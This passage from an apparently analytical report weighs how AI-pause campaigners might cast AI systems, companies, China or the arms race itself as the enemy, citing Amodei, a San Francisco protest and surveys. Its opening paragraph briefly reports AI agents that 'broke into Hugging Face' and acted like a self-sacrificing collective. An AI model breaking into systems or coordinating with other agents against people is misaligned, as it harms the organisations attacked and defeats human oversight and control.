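Campaigners could make AI systems the enemy instead of companies. Amodei compared the agents that broke into Hugging Face to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. An enemy made up of AI systems would include no voters or employees, and Republicans and Democrats could oppose it together. By this report's definitions, AI systems would be an impersonal enemy, as polio was, unless people came to think of them as a kind of person.

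Unlike polio, AI is something people chat to and ask for help with homework, and those who find it useful may not be able to hate it. At the November protest in San Francisco, one man carried a placard, made with the help of AI, that showed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as humanoids on the protesters' side, walking away from a race. A machine also can't grant a demand, so a campaign would still need a company or a government as its target. And if the story is about rogue machines, a company can present itself as the hero who will build a safer one.

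Fear of rival countries already influences AI policy more than fear of any other enemy, and people who want faster AI development invoke it most. They argue that someone will build very powerful AI, that it would be terrible if China did so first, and that the United States therefore must not slow down. The September survey found that most Americans want their country to develop AI faster than China.

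Amodei uses part of this argument. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The article says he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Unlike the people who only want to win, he also wants an agreement with the Chinese government, and he praised the White House for arranging a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents.

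Hostility to a rival makes such an agreement harder. A government that cares most about staying ahead of China, as Tajfel's boys cared about staying ahead of the other group, may reject a joint pause even if it would leave both countries safer. It would be like a company in the table above that chooses 2 over 5 as long as its rival gets less. A conditional promise can't persuade a government with these priorities.

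Stop the AI Race answers the China argument by including China in the halt. The group treats the race itself as the enemy, as the nuclear freeze movement did, and warns on one of its placards that nobody wins a race off a cliff. A treaty would require the US and Chinese governments to sign and to let each other check compliance. Campaigners who want one therefore risk less by making an enemy of OpenAI than by making an enemy of China.
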